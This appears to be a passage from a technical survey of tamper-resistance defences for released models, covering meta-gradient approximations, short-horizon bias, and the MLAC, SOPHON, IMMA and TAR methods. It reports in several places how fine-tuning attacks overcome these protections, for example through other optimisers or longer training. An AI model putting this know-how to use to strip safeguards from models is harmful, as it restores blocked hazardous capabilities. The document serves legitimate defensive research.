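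The first term is the outer gradient at the attacked weights. The second term accounts for how a change in $\theta$ alters the attacker's gradient, and therefore the step the attacker takes. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) tested a first-order version of MAML alongside the full method. The first-order version drops the second term, which amounts to assuming that a small change in $\theta$ would not alter the attacker's steps. It needs only the weights at the end of the attack, with no second derivatives or stored trajectory.

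To see what a defender loses, let the outer loss be $-L_{\text{att}}$ and write $g$ for the attacker's gradient at $\theta$. For a small learning rate, one step leaves the attacker with a loss of about

$$L_{\text{att}}(\theta_1) \approx L_{\text{att}}(\theta) - \alpha \|g\|^2.$$

The defender can raise this in two ways: by making the harmful loss higher at the start, or by making the attacker's gradient smaller so that the step gains less. The two versions of the meta-gradient treat these differently:

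$$\text{exact: } -g + 2\alpha H_0 g, \qquad \text{first-order: } -g + \alpha H_0 g.$$

The $H_0 g$ term is what shrinks the attacker's gradient, and its coefficient is half as large in the first-order version. The term appears in that version only because the outer gradient is evaluated after the step, where the curvature has already affected it.

Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, derived the same two-to-one ratio for longer inner loops with random batches of data. The second term then involves the dot product of gradients from different batches. Ordinary meta-learning increases this product, so a step on one batch also improves performance on the others. A defender flips the sign to reduce it, so learning from some harmful examples helps less with the rest. The derivation holds only when $\alpha$ times the number of steps is small.

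For long attacks the error can be much larger than a factor of two. On the quadratic with $\alpha h = 0.1$ and 64 steps, the first-order estimate is about 850 times the true meta-gradient. Where $\alpha h = 0.001$ it is only 7% too large, and on the hill it is 446 times too small. Because the error differs between directions, the estimate points the wrong way, and the defender can't correct it by lowering the outer learning rate. *Large-Scale Meta-Learning with Continual Trajectory Shifting* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives a rule for when the shortcut is safe. It says $\alpha h K$ should be well below 1, where $h$ bounds the size of the curvature, but for the quadratic it is 6.4.

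The shortcut did well in early tests, which had short inner loops. Finn and colleagues found it about a third faster than full MAML and nearly as accurate, perhaps because networks that use ReLU, a common type of unit, are close to linear over short distances and so have small second derivatives. On Mini-ImageNet, where a model must learn five new image classes from one example of each, first-order MAML scored 48.1% and the full method 48.7%. The gap was wider on a harder version of Omniglot, a test with handwritten characters. With 20 new characters and one example of each, first-order MAML scored 89.4% and the full method 95.8%. The much larger drop in *GradMem* also occurred with a short inner loop, so a small number of steps does not make the approximation safe.

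The theory is less favourable to first-order MAML than these scores. In *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms*, Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2019) proved that full MAML can make the meta-gradient as small as desired, while the first-order version cannot guarantee this however long it runs. They also proposed a Hessian-free variant that keeps the guarantee by estimating Hessian-vector products from differences between gradients. For a long attack, this variant would avoid second derivatives but would still have to revisit every intermediate set of weights.

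### Reptile

Nichol and colleagues also introduced Reptile, which does not even compute an outer gradient. It fine-tunes the model on a task and then moves the starting weights part of the way towards the result. In the notation used here, its substitute for the meta-gradient is

$$g_{\text{Reptile}} = \frac{\theta - \theta_K}{K\alpha},$$

which, for plain gradient descent, is the average of the attacker's gradients along the path. A defender would reverse the sign and move the start away from where the attack ended. With one step, this is ordinary gradient ascent on the harmful loss, with no simulation of an attack in any useful sense. With more steps the later gradients contribute some information about curvature, though less than in first-order MAML. Reptile also has no place for a separate outer loss, so a defender could not use it to push the attacked model towards uncertainty or safe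 responses.

On Omniglot's 20-character test, Reptile scored 89.4%, the same as first-order MAML. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) describes the bias of first-order MAML as irreducible and Reptile's as not clear in general. A more specific worry for a defender is that Reptile's average includes the large gradients from the start of the attack, which mostly show where the harmful loss is steep and give little information about what will still hold the attacker back at the end.

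### Truncated backpropagation

A third way to save memory is to run the exact backward pass through only the last $r$ steps. *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (Shaban, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) showed that the error from truncation shrinks exponentially as $r$ grows if the inner loss curves upwards in every direction near the end of training.

Experiments by Shaban and colleagues support this. In one, half the labels on 5,000 training images were wrong, and the outer loop learned how much weight to give each image. The inner loop trained a classifier for 100 steps. Backpropagating through one step gave 87.5% test accuracy, five steps gave 88.1% and all 100 gave 88.3%. On an Omniglot task with 50 inner steps, backpropagating through ten took 0.7 seconds per outer update, compared with 2.2 for all 50, and accuracy was no lower. When they removed the regularisation that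 held the weights near a learned centre, the error no longer decayed exponentially.

These experiments tuned quantities that influence every inner step, such as the weight on each image, so the last few steps contain much of the information. Truncation is a problem for tamper resistance because the starting weights are tuned instead. They enter only at step 0 and affect the outer loss only through the whole chain of steps. A backward pass that stops early never reaches them, so strictly speaking their truncated gradient is zero.

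A defender could use the vector from wherever the backward pass stops as the meta-gradient. This sets the earlier factors to the identity, so it is a compromise between the exact and first-order versions. On the quadratic, going back through eight of the 64 steps reduces the overestimate from about 850-fold to 365-fold.

Truncation fits simulated LoRA attacks better, because the frozen released weights affect every step. Even there, Shaban and colleagues' strongest result may not hold, because it requires that any direct effect of the outer variables on the outer loss does not interfere with their effect through training. Under LoRA, the released weights directly affect the outer loss, since the attacked model still computes with them. Shaban and colleagues built an example in which such interference prevents the outer loop from converging to the right point.

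### Implicit differentiation

Rajeswaran and colleagues avoided the path altogether. They changed the inner problem by adding a penalty of strength $\rho$ for moving away from the start:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\; L_{\text{att}}(\phi) + \frac{\rho}{2}\|\phi - \theta\|^2.$$

At the minimum the gradient of this expression is zero, so $\phi^* = \theta - \tfrac{1}{\rho}\nabla L_{\text{att}}(\phi^*)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\theta$ and rearranging gives

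$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = \Big(I + \frac{1}{\rho} H(\phi^*)\Big)^{-1}.$$

The implicit gradient depends only on the final weights, not on the optimiser's path or number of steps. It involves a matrix inverse that would be impossible to compute directly for a large model, so Rajeswaran and colleagues used the conjugate gradient method, which approximates the inverse's effect on one vector through repeated Hessian-vector products. Five rounds were enough in their experiments. Memory use stayed constant as the inner loop grew, whereas ordinary MAML filled a 12 GB GPU at about 16 steps. The best version scored 96.2% on the 20-character Omniglot test, slightly above full MAML.

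The formula assumes that the attacker accepts the penalty, which keeps the weights near $\theta$, and trains to convergence. A real attacker has no reason to accept the penalty. Fine-tuning for harm may move the weights far from $\theta$, and it may stop after 50 steps or 5,000, whenever the model becomes useful enough to the attacker.

Removing the tether does not fix the method. In the quadratic, the factor $1/(1 + h/\rho)$ falls to zero as $\rho$ does, because a fully converged attack ends at $c$ from any start. The defender usually wants to make convergence slower, but the converged solution contains no information about speed. Neural networks add a further difficulty because they have many solutions, and the start may determine which one the attack reaches. Metz and colleagues point out that implicit gradients are well defined only when the inner process settles on a single fixed point.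 Shaban and colleagues warn that if the defender applies the formula to an unfinished attack, the resulting gradient has uncontrolled error, and following it may not even reduce the outer loss.

The penalty must also be strong enough to outweigh any negative curvature. If $\rho$ equals the size of a negative curvature, the matrix has no inverse. The guarantees of Rajeswaran and colleagues also require the whole penalised problem to curve upwards. Such a strong penalty would remove the regions of negative curvature, where a small change in the starting point has the most effect.

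Unrolling a short run is also an unreliable way to approximate the converged case. *The Curse of Unrolling* (2022) analyses quadratic inner problems that change with the outer variable. With step sizes that give fast long-run convergence, the error in the unrolled derivative grows before it shrinks, and it grows for longer when the curvature is more uneven.

### Gradient-free estimates

Evolution strategies treat the attack as a black box. The defender adds a small random change to the starting weights, runs the attack, and records the outer loss. Running a second attack with the opposite change shows which direction was better. Let $F(\theta)$ be the outer loss after an attack that starts from $\theta$. With $n$ random changes $\epsilon_i$ of standard deviation $\sigma$, the estimate is

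$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma^2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon_i \big[F(\theta + \epsilon_i) - F(\theta - \epsilon_i)\big].$$

This method needs neither second derivatives nor a stored trajectory. It works even when the outer loss has no usable gradient, so in principle a defender could optimise the attack success rate directly. It estimates the slope of a smoothed version of $F$, averaged over nearby starts, which helps when $F$ is jagged. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018) combined these estimates with ordinary backpropagated gradients, giving more weight to whichever was less noisy. This avoided exploding gradients and allowed longer unrolls.

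Black-box gradient estimates are hard to use here because the model has so many weights. A thousand random directions in a space of 8 billion dimensions capture, on average, about one eight-millionth of the squared length of the gradient. Running two 64-step attacks for each direction takes 128,000 attack steps per outer update, while the exact method with checkpoints takes the equivalent of 200 to 250. Metz and colleagues accept that black-box estimates are, in theory, worse by a factor of the dimension, but still recommend them where backpropagated gradients explode.

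*Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) introduced persistent evolution strategies (PES), a method that reduces the computation needed for long inner loops by splitting the run into short segments and updating the outer variables after each one. Truncated evolution strategies do the same but ignore how earlier random changes affect the current segment, which biases the gradient estimate. PES removes this bias by keeping a running total of the random changes each copy of the run has received and weighting that copy's loss by the total.

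They tested PES on a problem with one outer variable for which short unrolls give a gradient of the wrong sign. Backpropagation diverged with unrolls of one or ten steps, and moved the variable in the right direction with unrolls of 100. PES, with 1,000 copies of the run, did about as well as the exact gradient. Their largest hyperparameter experiment tuned 29 settings at once.

PES is fast when the outer variables act throughout the run. Here the defender randomly changes only the starting weights, so there are no later changes to accumulate, and must wait for the whole attack to finish before seeing the effect. PES therefore has no real advantage over ordinary evolution strategies for this problem.

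### The estimates on a model with two weights

A quadratic with two weights shows how the estimates differ in direction as well as size. Suppose the curvature is 100 for one weight and 1 for the other, $\alpha = 0.001$, and each weight starts at a distance of 1 from its minimum. Each step of the attack removes a tenth of the remaining distance in the sharp direction and a thousandth in the flat one. After 64 steps, almost all the remaining loss comes from the flat direction. The table lists each estimate of the gradient of the adaptation loss with respect to the starting weights. A defender would follow this gradient to increase the loss.

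| Estimate, $K = 64$ | Sharp direction | Flat direction | Flat divided by sharp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.00014 | 0.88 | 6,300 |
| First-order | 0.12 | 0.94 | 8 |
| Backward pass through last 8 steps | 0.05 | 0.93 | 18 |
| Implicit, $\rho = 1/(\alpha K)$ | 1.8 | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| Reptile | 15.6 | 0.97 | 0.06 |

The choice of $\rho$ follows a standard rule for matching a penalty to a run of limited length, but the implicit method still gives more weight to the sharp direction, where it achieves nothing against the real attack. Reptile also favours the sharp direction, by a factor of 16. The first-order estimate is far too large in the sharp direction but still favours the flat one, because it measures the outer gradient after the attack has removed most of the difference. Evolution strategies would match the exact row on average, with noise. Both curvatures in this example are positive,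 which makes the first-order method look better than it would with negative curvature, where it greatly underestimates the effect of a change.

### Short-horizon bias

Every estimate so far takes the length of the simulated attack as given, but in the two-weight model the best defence depends on that length. Suppose the defender can move only one of the weights a distance of 1 from its minimum. After a four-step attack, moving the sharp weight leaves the attacker with a loss of 21.5, and moving the flat one leaves a loss of 0.5. After 64 steps, the losses are 0.00007 and 0.44. The flat weight becomes the better choice at about 22 steps. A defender who simulates 10 steps, even with an exact meta-gradient, would therefore move the sharp weight, which is nearly worthless against a 64-step attack. With the first-order estimate, the defender would prefer the sharp weight until about 44 steps.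 Moving the flat weight only delays the attacker, whose loss falls to 0.00002 after 5,000 steps.

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, named and measured this problem for learning rates. They tuned learning-rate schedules to minimise the loss of a small digit classifier after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps, then trained for 20,000 steps with each. The schedule tuned for 100 steps ended with a training loss more than a thousand times that of the schedule tuned for 20,000, because it cut the learning rate too early. An early cut lowers the loss quickly by reducing random jitter in sharply curved directions, but training then makes very little progress in flat directions.

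For learning rates, the bias arises only when gradients are noisy and curvature is uneven. Wu and colleagues showed this on a noisy quadratic with 1,000 dimensions. A schedule optimised one step at a time ended with a loss of 63.9 after 250 steps, against 4.25 for a schedule optimised over the full run. When they removed the noise, the two schedules matched. For starting weights, the bias can occur without noise, since the two-weight example has none and still gives the wrong answer at short horizons.

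Wu and colleagues make an exception for few-shot learning, where a short horizon is appropriate because the model will take only a few gradient steps in use. MAML's early successes were on such tasks. A defender can't assume that an attack will be short, because the attacker chooses the number of steps $T$ and can continue past the point where the simulated attack stops.

Shin and colleagues extend the concern to starting weights, in ordinary meta-learning for image classification. They found that large, varied tasks need many more inner steps than few-shot learning does, and they warn that shorter inner loops would introduce short-horizon bias. But long inner loops take a lot of compute. With ten tasks and 1,000 steps each, a standard method takes 10,000 gradient steps before it updates the starting weights once. They instead update the starting weights after every inner step and add the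 same change to the current weights of each run, which then continues as though it had begun from the new starting weights. As the inner loop grows from one step to 1,000, the method updates the starting weights 1,000 times.

The shift relies on the first-order approximation, which assumes that moving the start moves the current weights by the same amount. Shin and colleagues show that the accumulated error grows with the square of the number of steps, and in proportion to the curvature and both learning rates. On the quadratic with $\alpha h = 0.1$, changing the start should have almost no effect on the weights 64 steps later, but the method would move them by the full amount of the change.

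## 2022 to early 2024: blocking chosen tasks in small models

The first defences of this kind protected models with 4 million to about a billion weights, and each blocked a task the defender had chosen in advance. Memory was hardly an obstacle for the smallest model, BERT-tiny, because sixteen copies of its weights, with Adam's running averages, fit in less than 1 GB. The harder problem was deciding how the attacked model should fail. A defender who simply maximises its loss may get a model that gives exactly the wrong answers, or a training run that diverges.

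### The task-blocking problem

Henderson and colleagues, who first posted their work in 2022, called the goal "task blocking". The defender picks a harmful task and a desired one, and tries to make the released model no better a starting point for the harmful task than random weights. They called the result a self-destructing model, but it is an ordinary set of weights that responds poorly to fine-tuning on the harmful task.

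Blocking can cost the attacker data or compute. When labelled examples are scarce, a pre-trained model is valuable because it learns from only a few of them. Henderson and colleagues measure this head start with the attacker's advantage defined in the first section, averaged over several dataset sizes. When examples are cheap, even a model with random weights may eventually learn the task, and the pre-trained model only gets the attacker there sooner. The compute it saves in reaching a performance level $p$ is

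$$\mathcal{E}^{p}_{\text{compute}}(\theta) = C(\mathcal{F}, \theta^r, p) - C(\mathcal{F}, \theta, p),$$

where $\theta^r$ is a model with random weights and $C$ is the cost of reaching $p$ from a given start using the attacker's set of procedures $\mathcal{F}$. The cost could be in arithmetic operations, training steps, hours or the number of settings tried. Henderson and colleagues measured only the data cost in their experiment. Later work on language models mostly asks how many steps of fine-tuning a defence can withstand, which is closer to the compute cost.

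### MLAC step by step

Meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) extends an older technique called adversarial censoring. That technique attaches a small classifier to a model's internal features, trains the classifier on the unwanted task, and changes the features so that the classifier does worse. MLAC also simulates an attacker fine-tuning the features themselves.

MLAC splits the model into a body with weights $\theta$, which turns text into features, and a small output layer, or head, which turns features into a prediction. The desired task uses a head $w_d$, and the harmful task uses a head $w_h$. Each outer step goes as follows.

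1. The defender draws an attack procedure, such as $K$ steps of Adam, and fresh batches of data for both tasks.
2. The simulated attack fine-tunes the body and the harmful head for $K$ steps with learning rate $\alpha_h$, producing attacked weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$.
3. The defender measures the harmful loss $\ell^h_k$ after every step $k$, on a separate batch, and the desired loss $\ell^d$ at the original weights.
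4. The defender updates the body to lower the desired loss and raise the average harmful loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \Big( \ell^d - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell^h_k \Big).$$

5. The harmful head $w_h$ and the learning rate $\alpha_h$ move the opposite way, to lower the average harmful loss. The desired head trains as usual.

The last step makes the simulated attacker stronger as training goes on. MLAC starts each attack with a head and a learning rate that have worked well so far. With a random head, a 16-step attack might use most of its steps just to train the head to use the features, so the defender would be trained against a weak attacker.

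Averaging the loss over the whole attack makes some sense because a real attacker can stop at any point, but it worsens short-horizon bias by counting early steps as much as late ones. In the two-weight model of the previous section, a defender who uses only the final loss correctly prefers to move the flat weight once the attack is longer than about 22 steps. A defender who uses the average loss keeps preferring the sharp weight until the attack is about 960 steps long.

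#### Label flipping

When the harmful task has only two possible labels, the outer loop can easily make the loss enormous by making the model confidently wrong about every example. Its accuracy falls to 0%, but it still separates the two classes, so an attacker who notices this can reverse every prediction and get 100%.

Henderson and colleagues counter this with a calibration layer. Before computing the harmful loss, MLAC applies a small linear map $W$ to the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. It chooses the map that makes the correct labels most likely:

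$$W^\star = \arg\max_{-1 \le W \le 1} \sum_i \log p_W(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $p_W$ is the probability after applying the map and every entry of $W$ lies between $-1$ and 1. If the model has flipped the labels, $W^\star$ swaps them back and the loss is low again, so the outer loop gains nothing from flipping. The fit is a convex optimisation problem, and the defender can differentiate through its solution.

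Calibration also caps the average loss on the batch at $\log 2$, or about 0.69, because setting $W$ to zero is always allowed and gives both labels a probability of one half. The defender reaches that cap only if no such map can use the logits to beat guessing.

### Hiding gender from BERT-tiny

Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on professional biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. The desired task was to identify the profession and the harmful task was to identify the gender, a stand-in for software that picks out members of a persecuted group from their writing or records. The pronouns in the original biographies made gender so easy to identify that even a model with random weights reached over 90% accuracy with ten examples. Pre-training therefore gave an attacker almost no advantage for a defence to remove, so the researchers replaced all the pronouns with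 "they" and "their".

They trained BERT-tiny for 50,000 outer steps and then attacked it. Each attack used a limited number of labelled biographies and a search over 50 fine-tuning runs, which varied the learning rate, the batch size, the maximum number of steps and which layers to freeze. The search picked the best settings using the whole evaluation set, which a real attacker would not have. They repeated everything six times with different random seeds and subsets of the data.

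With $K = 16$, the protected model learned to identify gender about as well as a model with random weights at every dataset size, even though the attacks ran for up to 1,000 steps. Adversarial censoring, which is MLAC with $K = 0$ and no calibration, had no visible effect on the fine-tuned model. This comparison is the most informative in the paper because both methods used the same data and tried to block the same task, but only the one that simulated fine-tuning resisted it. Calibration helped slightly on average.

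Given short-horizon bias, resistance to attacks 60 times longer than the simulated ones seems surprising. The attacker's lack of data may partly explain it. An attacker with only a few dozen examples soon fits them all and gains little from further steps, so 1,000 steps may not have been much harder to resist than 100. An attacker with plenty of data would be a harder test.

The experiment covers one pair of tasks and a model nearly 2,000 times smaller than the 8-billion-parameter model that TAR later protected. The attackers and the defender drew their examples from the same dataset, and no attacker used adapters such as LoRA. The protected model learned to identify professions from a few examples better than ordinary BERT-tiny did, but MLAC had trained it on that task. Henderson and colleagues left open whether the protected model would remain easy to fine-tune for other legitimate purposes.

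### SOPHON's two loops

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, applied the idea to larger image models and longer simulated attacks. Like Henderson and colleagues, they compared the attacker's result with training from scratch. An attacker partly succeeds if the result is better than training from scratch but worse than it would be with the unprotected model.

MLAC combines both goals in a single update, while SOPHON alternates between two loops. In the suppression loop, the defender runs three simulated attacks of $K = 50$ Adam steps, with learning rates drawn from five values between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-2}$ and batch sizes between 50 and 250. An attack may start from the whole model or from a copy with a random final layer. After every attack step, the defender measures an outer loss on other examples of the blocked task, then updates $\theta$ to reduce the sum of these losses.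 The repair loop is an ordinary training step on the original task. The two loops have separate learning rates, which set the balance between resistance and retained ability.

Deng and colleagues ran 800 rounds of this, for a total of 120,000 simulated attack steps. They used the first-order approximation to save computation and acknowledge that this may have made the method less accurate.

### Why maximising cross-entropy diverges

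A classifier with $C$ classes computes logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ and turns them into probabilities $\hat{y}_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. If class 1 is correct, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\log \hat{y}_1 = -z_1 + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial z_i} = \hat{y}_i - y_i,$$

where $y_1 = 1$ and the other $y_i$ are zero. The slope for the correct logit is $\hat{y}_1 - 1$. Ordinary training drives $\hat{y}_1$ towards 1, so the slope shrinks and training settles down. A defender who maximises the loss drives $\hat{y}_1$ towards 0, where the slope has its greatest size. The worse the model gets, the harder the gradient pushes it to get worse still, and there is no minimum at which it could stop. The weights behind the logits can grow until the loss jumps about or overflows.

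Deng and colleagues saw this happen. They show five failed runs with cross-entropy as the outer loss, in which the loss diverged, changed abruptly or turned into "not a number". They propose two replacements, both of which the defender minimises. Inverse cross-entropy is

$$L_{\text{ICE}} = -\log(1 - \hat{y}_1), \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{ICE}}}{\partial z_1} = \hat{y}_1.$$

It falls as the correct class becomes less likely, and its slope disappears as $\hat{y}_1$ reaches zero. The second replacement measures how far the model's probabilities are from a uniform distribution:

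$$L_{\text{KLU}} = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_j \log(C\hat{y}_j), \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{KLU}}}{\partial z_i} = \hat{y}_i - \frac{1}{C}.$$

Its slope is zero when every class has the same probability. The table gives the size of the slope for the correct logit with ten classes.

| Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy | Inverse cross-entropy | Divergence from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
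| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.099, back towards 0.1 |

Deng and colleagues used the two new losses in more than 200 training runs and saw no instability. Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, survey related defences and draw the same distinction. They call a loss "targeted" if it gives the model a definite wrong behaviour to learn and "untargeted" if it only maximises error. They conclude that targeted losses converge better.

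The two replacements also block different tasks. Inverse cross-entropy suppresses only the task defined by the labels it requires. Given photographs of faces labelled by race, it could suppress racial classification without suppressing other uses of the same photographs. Divergence from uniform suppresses every classification task on those images and needs no labels.

Inverse cross-entropy does not prevent label flipping, however, because the model can satisfy it by identifying the correct class and then avoiding it. This seems to have happened in some of SOPHON's results, where the protected model's accuracy on a ten-class test was about 1% after fine-tuning with very low learning rates. Guessing would give 10%, so the model's outputs must still have contained information about the correct class. A uniform output would give an attacker no such information.

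Image generators need a different loss. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise $\epsilon$ added to an image, usually by minimising the squared error $\|\epsilon - \hat{\epsilon}\|^2$. The gradient of this loss, $2(\hat{\epsilon} - \epsilon)$, grows with the error, so maximising the loss is unstable too. SOPHON instead minimises a "denial of service" loss, $\|\hat{\epsilon}\|^2$, whose gradient shrinks to zero as the model's prediction does. A model that predicts no noise removes none from the image.

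### What SOPHON withstood

In the main test, Deng and colleagues trained CAFormer, an image classifier with 54 million weights, on ten easy classes of photographs, and protected it against fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The defender and the attacker each had half of the CIFAR-10 training images. After 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, the protected model's accuracy was between 10.4% and 15.2%, depending on which layers the attacker retrained. The unprotected model reached about 85% when the attacker retrained all of it, and a model trained from scratch reached 62.7%. Protection lowered accuracy on the original photographs from 99.6% to 96.2%.

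They found similar resistance with four other classifiers and four other blocked datasets. On two digit datasets, accuracy stayed at 11.3% for MNIST during most of the attack and at 19.6% for SVHN throughout. These are the shares of the digit 1 in the two test sets, so the protected models were probably giving the same answer for every image.

These tests used gradient descent with momentum. Other common optimisers eventually overcame the protection on CIFAR-10, as this table of accuracies shows. Deng and colleagues extended only the attacks on the protected model to 50 epochs (passes through the training data).

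| Starting point and optimiser | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 15 epochs | 20 epochs | 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, Adam | 89.8% | 90.1% | 90.0% | 89.9% | – |
| Random weights, Adam | 62.7% | 63.4% | 63.8% | 63.5% | – |
| SOPHON, Adam | 9.8% | 10.0% | 23.2% | 50.2% | 75.6% |
| SOPHON, Adadelta | 12.3% | 17.6% | 31.4% | 56.4% | 78.8% |

The simulated attacks had used Adam, and the protection held against Adam for about 2,500 steps, or 50 times the length of the simulation. It then failed, and the attacker ended up with much better performance than training from scratch achieves. Deng and colleagues point out that the attacker needed about ten times as many epochs as training from scratch. By their own standard, the result is a partial success for the attacker, and it suggests that SOPHON delays fine-tuning more than it prevents it.

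A plausible explanation is that SOPHON moves the model to a point where the gradients for the blocked task are tiny. Momentum would then make almost no progress, while Adam and Adadelta would compensate by rescaling each weight's update. The single-weight model in the first section had the same weakness, since an attacker could make up for low curvature by raising the learning rate.

Deng and colleagues trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images, and blocked it from learning to generate faces. The protected model started with a loss of 0.990 on faces, close to the value of 1 that a model gets by always predicting zero noise. Fine-tuning reduced this to 0.750 after 15 epochs and 0.705 after 20. The loss was still falling when the experiment ended, so the results do not show how long the protection would last. The unprotected model reached 0.457 after one epoch, and a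 model trained from scratch reached 0.479 after 20. Protection raised the model's loss on its original images from 0.478 to 0.500.

### IMMA and text-to-image models

Anyone can fine-tune an open text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion on a few pictures, to copy a living artist's style or to bring back content that the developer had removed. Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, "immunise" such a model against one concept at a time. Their two-level problem is

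$$\max_{\theta}\; L(x_{\text{out}};\, \theta, \phi^\star) \quad \text{where} \quad \phi^\star = \arg\min_\phi L(x_{\text{in}};\, \theta, \phi).$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the weights the attacker trains, such as a LoRA correction, and $x_{\text{in}}$ and $x_{\text{out}}$ are separate batches of images of the blocked concept.

Solving the inner problem fully would take a complete fine-tuning run for each outer update. IMMA instead takes a single gradient step and starts the next simulated attack from the resulting $\phi$. Because $\theta$ changes little between updates, the adapter keeps improving, and after many updates the defender faces a well-trained attacker. When Zheng and Yeh reset $\phi$ at every update, the finished model could still learn the blocked concept. IMMA changes only the model's cross-attention layers, which relate the words of the prompt to the image.

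The main experiment used ten kinds of object. For each, Zheng and Yeh started with a version of Stable Diffusion from which an existing method had erased the object, and measured how often an image classifier recognised it in the model's pictures. The average was 1.3% after erasure. Three epochs of LoRA fine-tuning raised it to 45.5% without IMMA and only 2.2% with it. Results varied widely between objects. Without IMMA, fine-tuning raised the recognition rate to 91% for parachutes but only 2% for cassette players, so there was almost no relearning of cassette players to block.

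IMMA also damaged the model's other abilities, which Zheng and Yeh acknowledge as a limitation. Recognition of the other nine objects fell from 70.6% to 49.3% on average, and from 63.8% to 25.5% when garbage trucks were the blocked object. This may be partly because IMMA maximises the ordinary diffusion loss, which Deng and colleagues found unstable. Maximising the loss directly, without the inner loop, was worse because it ruined the pictures the model produced when Zheng and Yeh fine-tuned it on a different, harmless concept.

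### Later tests of SOPHON and IMMA

Hong and colleagues re-tested SOPHON and four other defences on two datasets, CIFAR and STL, using VGG-13, an older image classifier. The model had to keep its accuracy on one dataset and lose it on the other. Before any attack, SOPHON held accuracy on the blocked dataset to 24.8%. Fine-tuning the whole model with a tenth of the training data raised it to 72.9%, higher than for any of the other four defences, although SOPHON is the one they describe as simulating fine-tuning during training. Even before the attack, accuracy on the dataset SOPHON was supposed to preserve was 69.5%, compared with 88.2% for an ordinary model.

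This was a harder problem than the one Deng and colleagues set themselves. CIFAR and STL have nine of their ten classes in common, so the model had to recognise a truck in one dataset and fail to recognise it in the other. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, give a theoretical reason to expect trouble in such cases. They study attackers who freeze the model's features and train only a linear classifier on top. The speed of that training depends on the condition number of the Hessian, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value:

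$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}.$$

Gradient descent converges slowly when the condition number $\kappa$ is large. The paper defines a model as immunised if its features make $\kappa$ much larger for the harmful task than it would be on the raw data, without increasing $\kappa$ for the desired task or hurting performance there. It shows that, for linear features, whether this is possible depends on the angle between the main directions of variation in the two datasets. If those directions line up perfectly, no choice of features can make the harmful task slow to learn and the desired task fast.

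Zheng and Yeh, who created IMMA, also worked on this later paper, which notes that the original work never precisely defined an immunised model. The paper also tests a version of IMMA as a baseline, which immunised the model in only one of 90 pairs of tasks made from handwritten digits. On larger image classifiers, it made the harmful task slightly easier to learn, relative to the original task, in every setting tested. These tests used a linear attack on image classifiers, whereas IMMA was designed for text-to-image models, so the results are stronger evidence against its generality than against its original claims.

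Outside tests on text-to-image models confirm both IMMA's resistance to fine-tuning and the damage it causes. In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) found that models protected with IMMA produced pure noise when an attacker fine-tuned them on a blocked artist's style, but that IMMA also spoiled unrelated, safe concepts. The paper promotes a rival method, but Zheng and Yeh's own figures support the same conclusion. Blocking more concepts increases the damage. In *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging* (2024), running IMMA several times in a row, once per concept, also made the model worse at generating other concepts.

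Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested IMMA and three other defences in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*. They found that protection weakened substantially when the real attacker differed from the simulated one. In many cases, the model then relearned the blocked ability nearly as well as an unprotected model.

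## August 2024: the method reaches an 8-billion-parameter language model

Nobody had made this kind of defence work on a large language model before August 2024, when Tamirisa and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). They applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion weights, and presented a corrected version of the paper, with retrained models, at ICLR 2025. Most of their experiments were on blocking knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and a smaller set were on protecting the model's refusals.

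TAR uses the first-order approximation because the exact meta-gradient would have needed more memory than the available server had, even with checkpoints. TAR differs from MLAC and SOPHON mainly in its outer loss and in the safeguard it installs before any simulated attack begins.

### The initial safeguard

For each token in a passage, a language model keeps a vector of several thousand numbers, called the hidden state, and every layer adds something to it. TAR's first stage, random mapping, gives each token in the vocabulary a fixed random vector $r$. It then trains the model so that, on hazardous text, each token's hidden state $h$ points along that token's random vector:

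$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[1 - \left|\frac{h \cdot r}{\|h\|\,\|r\|}\right|\right] + L_{\text{LM}}(\theta; \text{retain}).$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so the first term reaches zero when they point in the same direction. Because a token's random vector doesn't depend on the words around it, a hidden state close to that vector can hold little information about what the passage means. The second term is the cross-entropy loss on harmless text.

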